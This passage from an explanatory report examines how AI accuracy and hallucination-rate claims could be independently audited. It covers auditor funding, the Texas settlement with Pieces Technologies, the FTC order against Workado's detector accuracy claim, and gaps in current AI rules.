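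Being paid by the companies they audit puts the same pressure on auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may rubber-stamp its claims, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They suggest other sources of funding, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, and business customers in high-stakes fields. They don't recommend any one of these because there is little evidence on which works best.

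Each funding source would influence what auditors examine. An insurer wants to estimate its future claims accurately, so it might pay for a careful test of drug doses and ignore errors about history. A group of hospitals would probably want tests on their own kinds of records. Readers can see this bias toward certain subjects more easily than pressure to soften a result, as long as the auditor states who paid and what the test covered.

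Independence rules also work only if there are enough auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized organizations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Audits of factual errors could draw on a much larger group, because doctors, lawyers and accountants can grade answers in their own fields without being AI experts.

### The error rate of a hospital tool

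Government investigators can demand records that a company would refuse to show an auditor. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products.

Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces had advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below one in 100,000, which is the same rate. A hospital couldn't understand either claim without knowing how "critical" differed from "severe" and whether Pieces was counting summaries or individual statements.

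*Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Paxton's investigation concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate and that the company's claims were deceptive. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. It signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state, and paid no settlement. No court ruled on the claims, so the case doesn't establish the true error rate.

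Such a low rate is very hard to demonstrate. If Pieces was counting summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 of them and find no severe error to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours.

Pieces had plenty of summaries to check, having recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But automated grading wouldn't easily solve the problem of checking them. At the claimed error rate, a grader that wrongly flagged just one good summary in 1,000 would produce at least 100 false alarms for every real error, and people would have to review them all.

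The settlement requires Pieces, whenever it advertises such a metric, to explain what the metric means and how the company calculates it. This explanation would help a hospital notice if the company had checked too few summaries or defined "severe" narrowly. The requirement is modest, because a company can explain its method without publishing any patient's records.

Under the state law reproduced in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, breaking such a promise counts as evidence of a violation unless the company can rebut it, and the state can reopen the matter at any time. But the terms bind only Pieces, so another company could still advertise a hallucination rate in Texas without publishing its method, although it would risk a similar investigation if the claim was misleading.

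### The 98% claim that the FTC challenged

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took up a similar dispute in 2025. Workado sold a tool that guessed whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC's complaint alleged that the company lacked evidence for this figure. In its explanation of the proposed settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC says the underlying model correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text.

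The FTC alleged that the model's developers had trained or adjusted it to classify academic writing, but Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing material. A tool could be 98% accurate on student essays and little better than chance on blog posts. Chatbot error rates have the same weakness when customers ask different kinds of questions from the ones the developer tested.

The FTC approved its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not make claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. It must keep that evidence and, under the terms the FTC published in May, post a description of it online within a day of making a claim. Most of the order lasts 20 years.

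The order covers only Workado's AI detectors, but it rests on a general ban on deceptive business practices that also applies to companies selling chatbots. Those companies need evidence for their accuracy claims, but it can come from their own tests. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standard of evidence for AI performance claims was still developing, and expects the standard to include information about how a company trained and tested its model.

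A claim can meet this standard and still be of little use to customers. For example, OpenAI may have excellent internal records supporting its claim of a 52.5% reduction, but customers would still need the underlying error rates.

### Whether the law requires outside checks

Texas and the FTC both acted after companies had advertised their figures. Requiring companies by law to have their error rates checked before advertising them would prevent more mistakes, but the main rules for advanced AI, as Brundage and colleagues described them in January 2026, include no such requirement.

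The closest thing to an audit requirement is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it must have outsiders evaluate their models if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed at the time. The code covers serious risks from models, not the accuracy of hallucination rates in launch posts.

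California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, only partly cover unintended model behavior, according to the same comparison. Legislators may have changed these rules since January. The comparison also omits laws on particular products, such as medical devices, so it doesn't rule out a narrower duty in force by late 2026. Under the rules it describes, a company could sign the European code, complete the required evaluations and still publish a hallucination rate that no outsider had checked.
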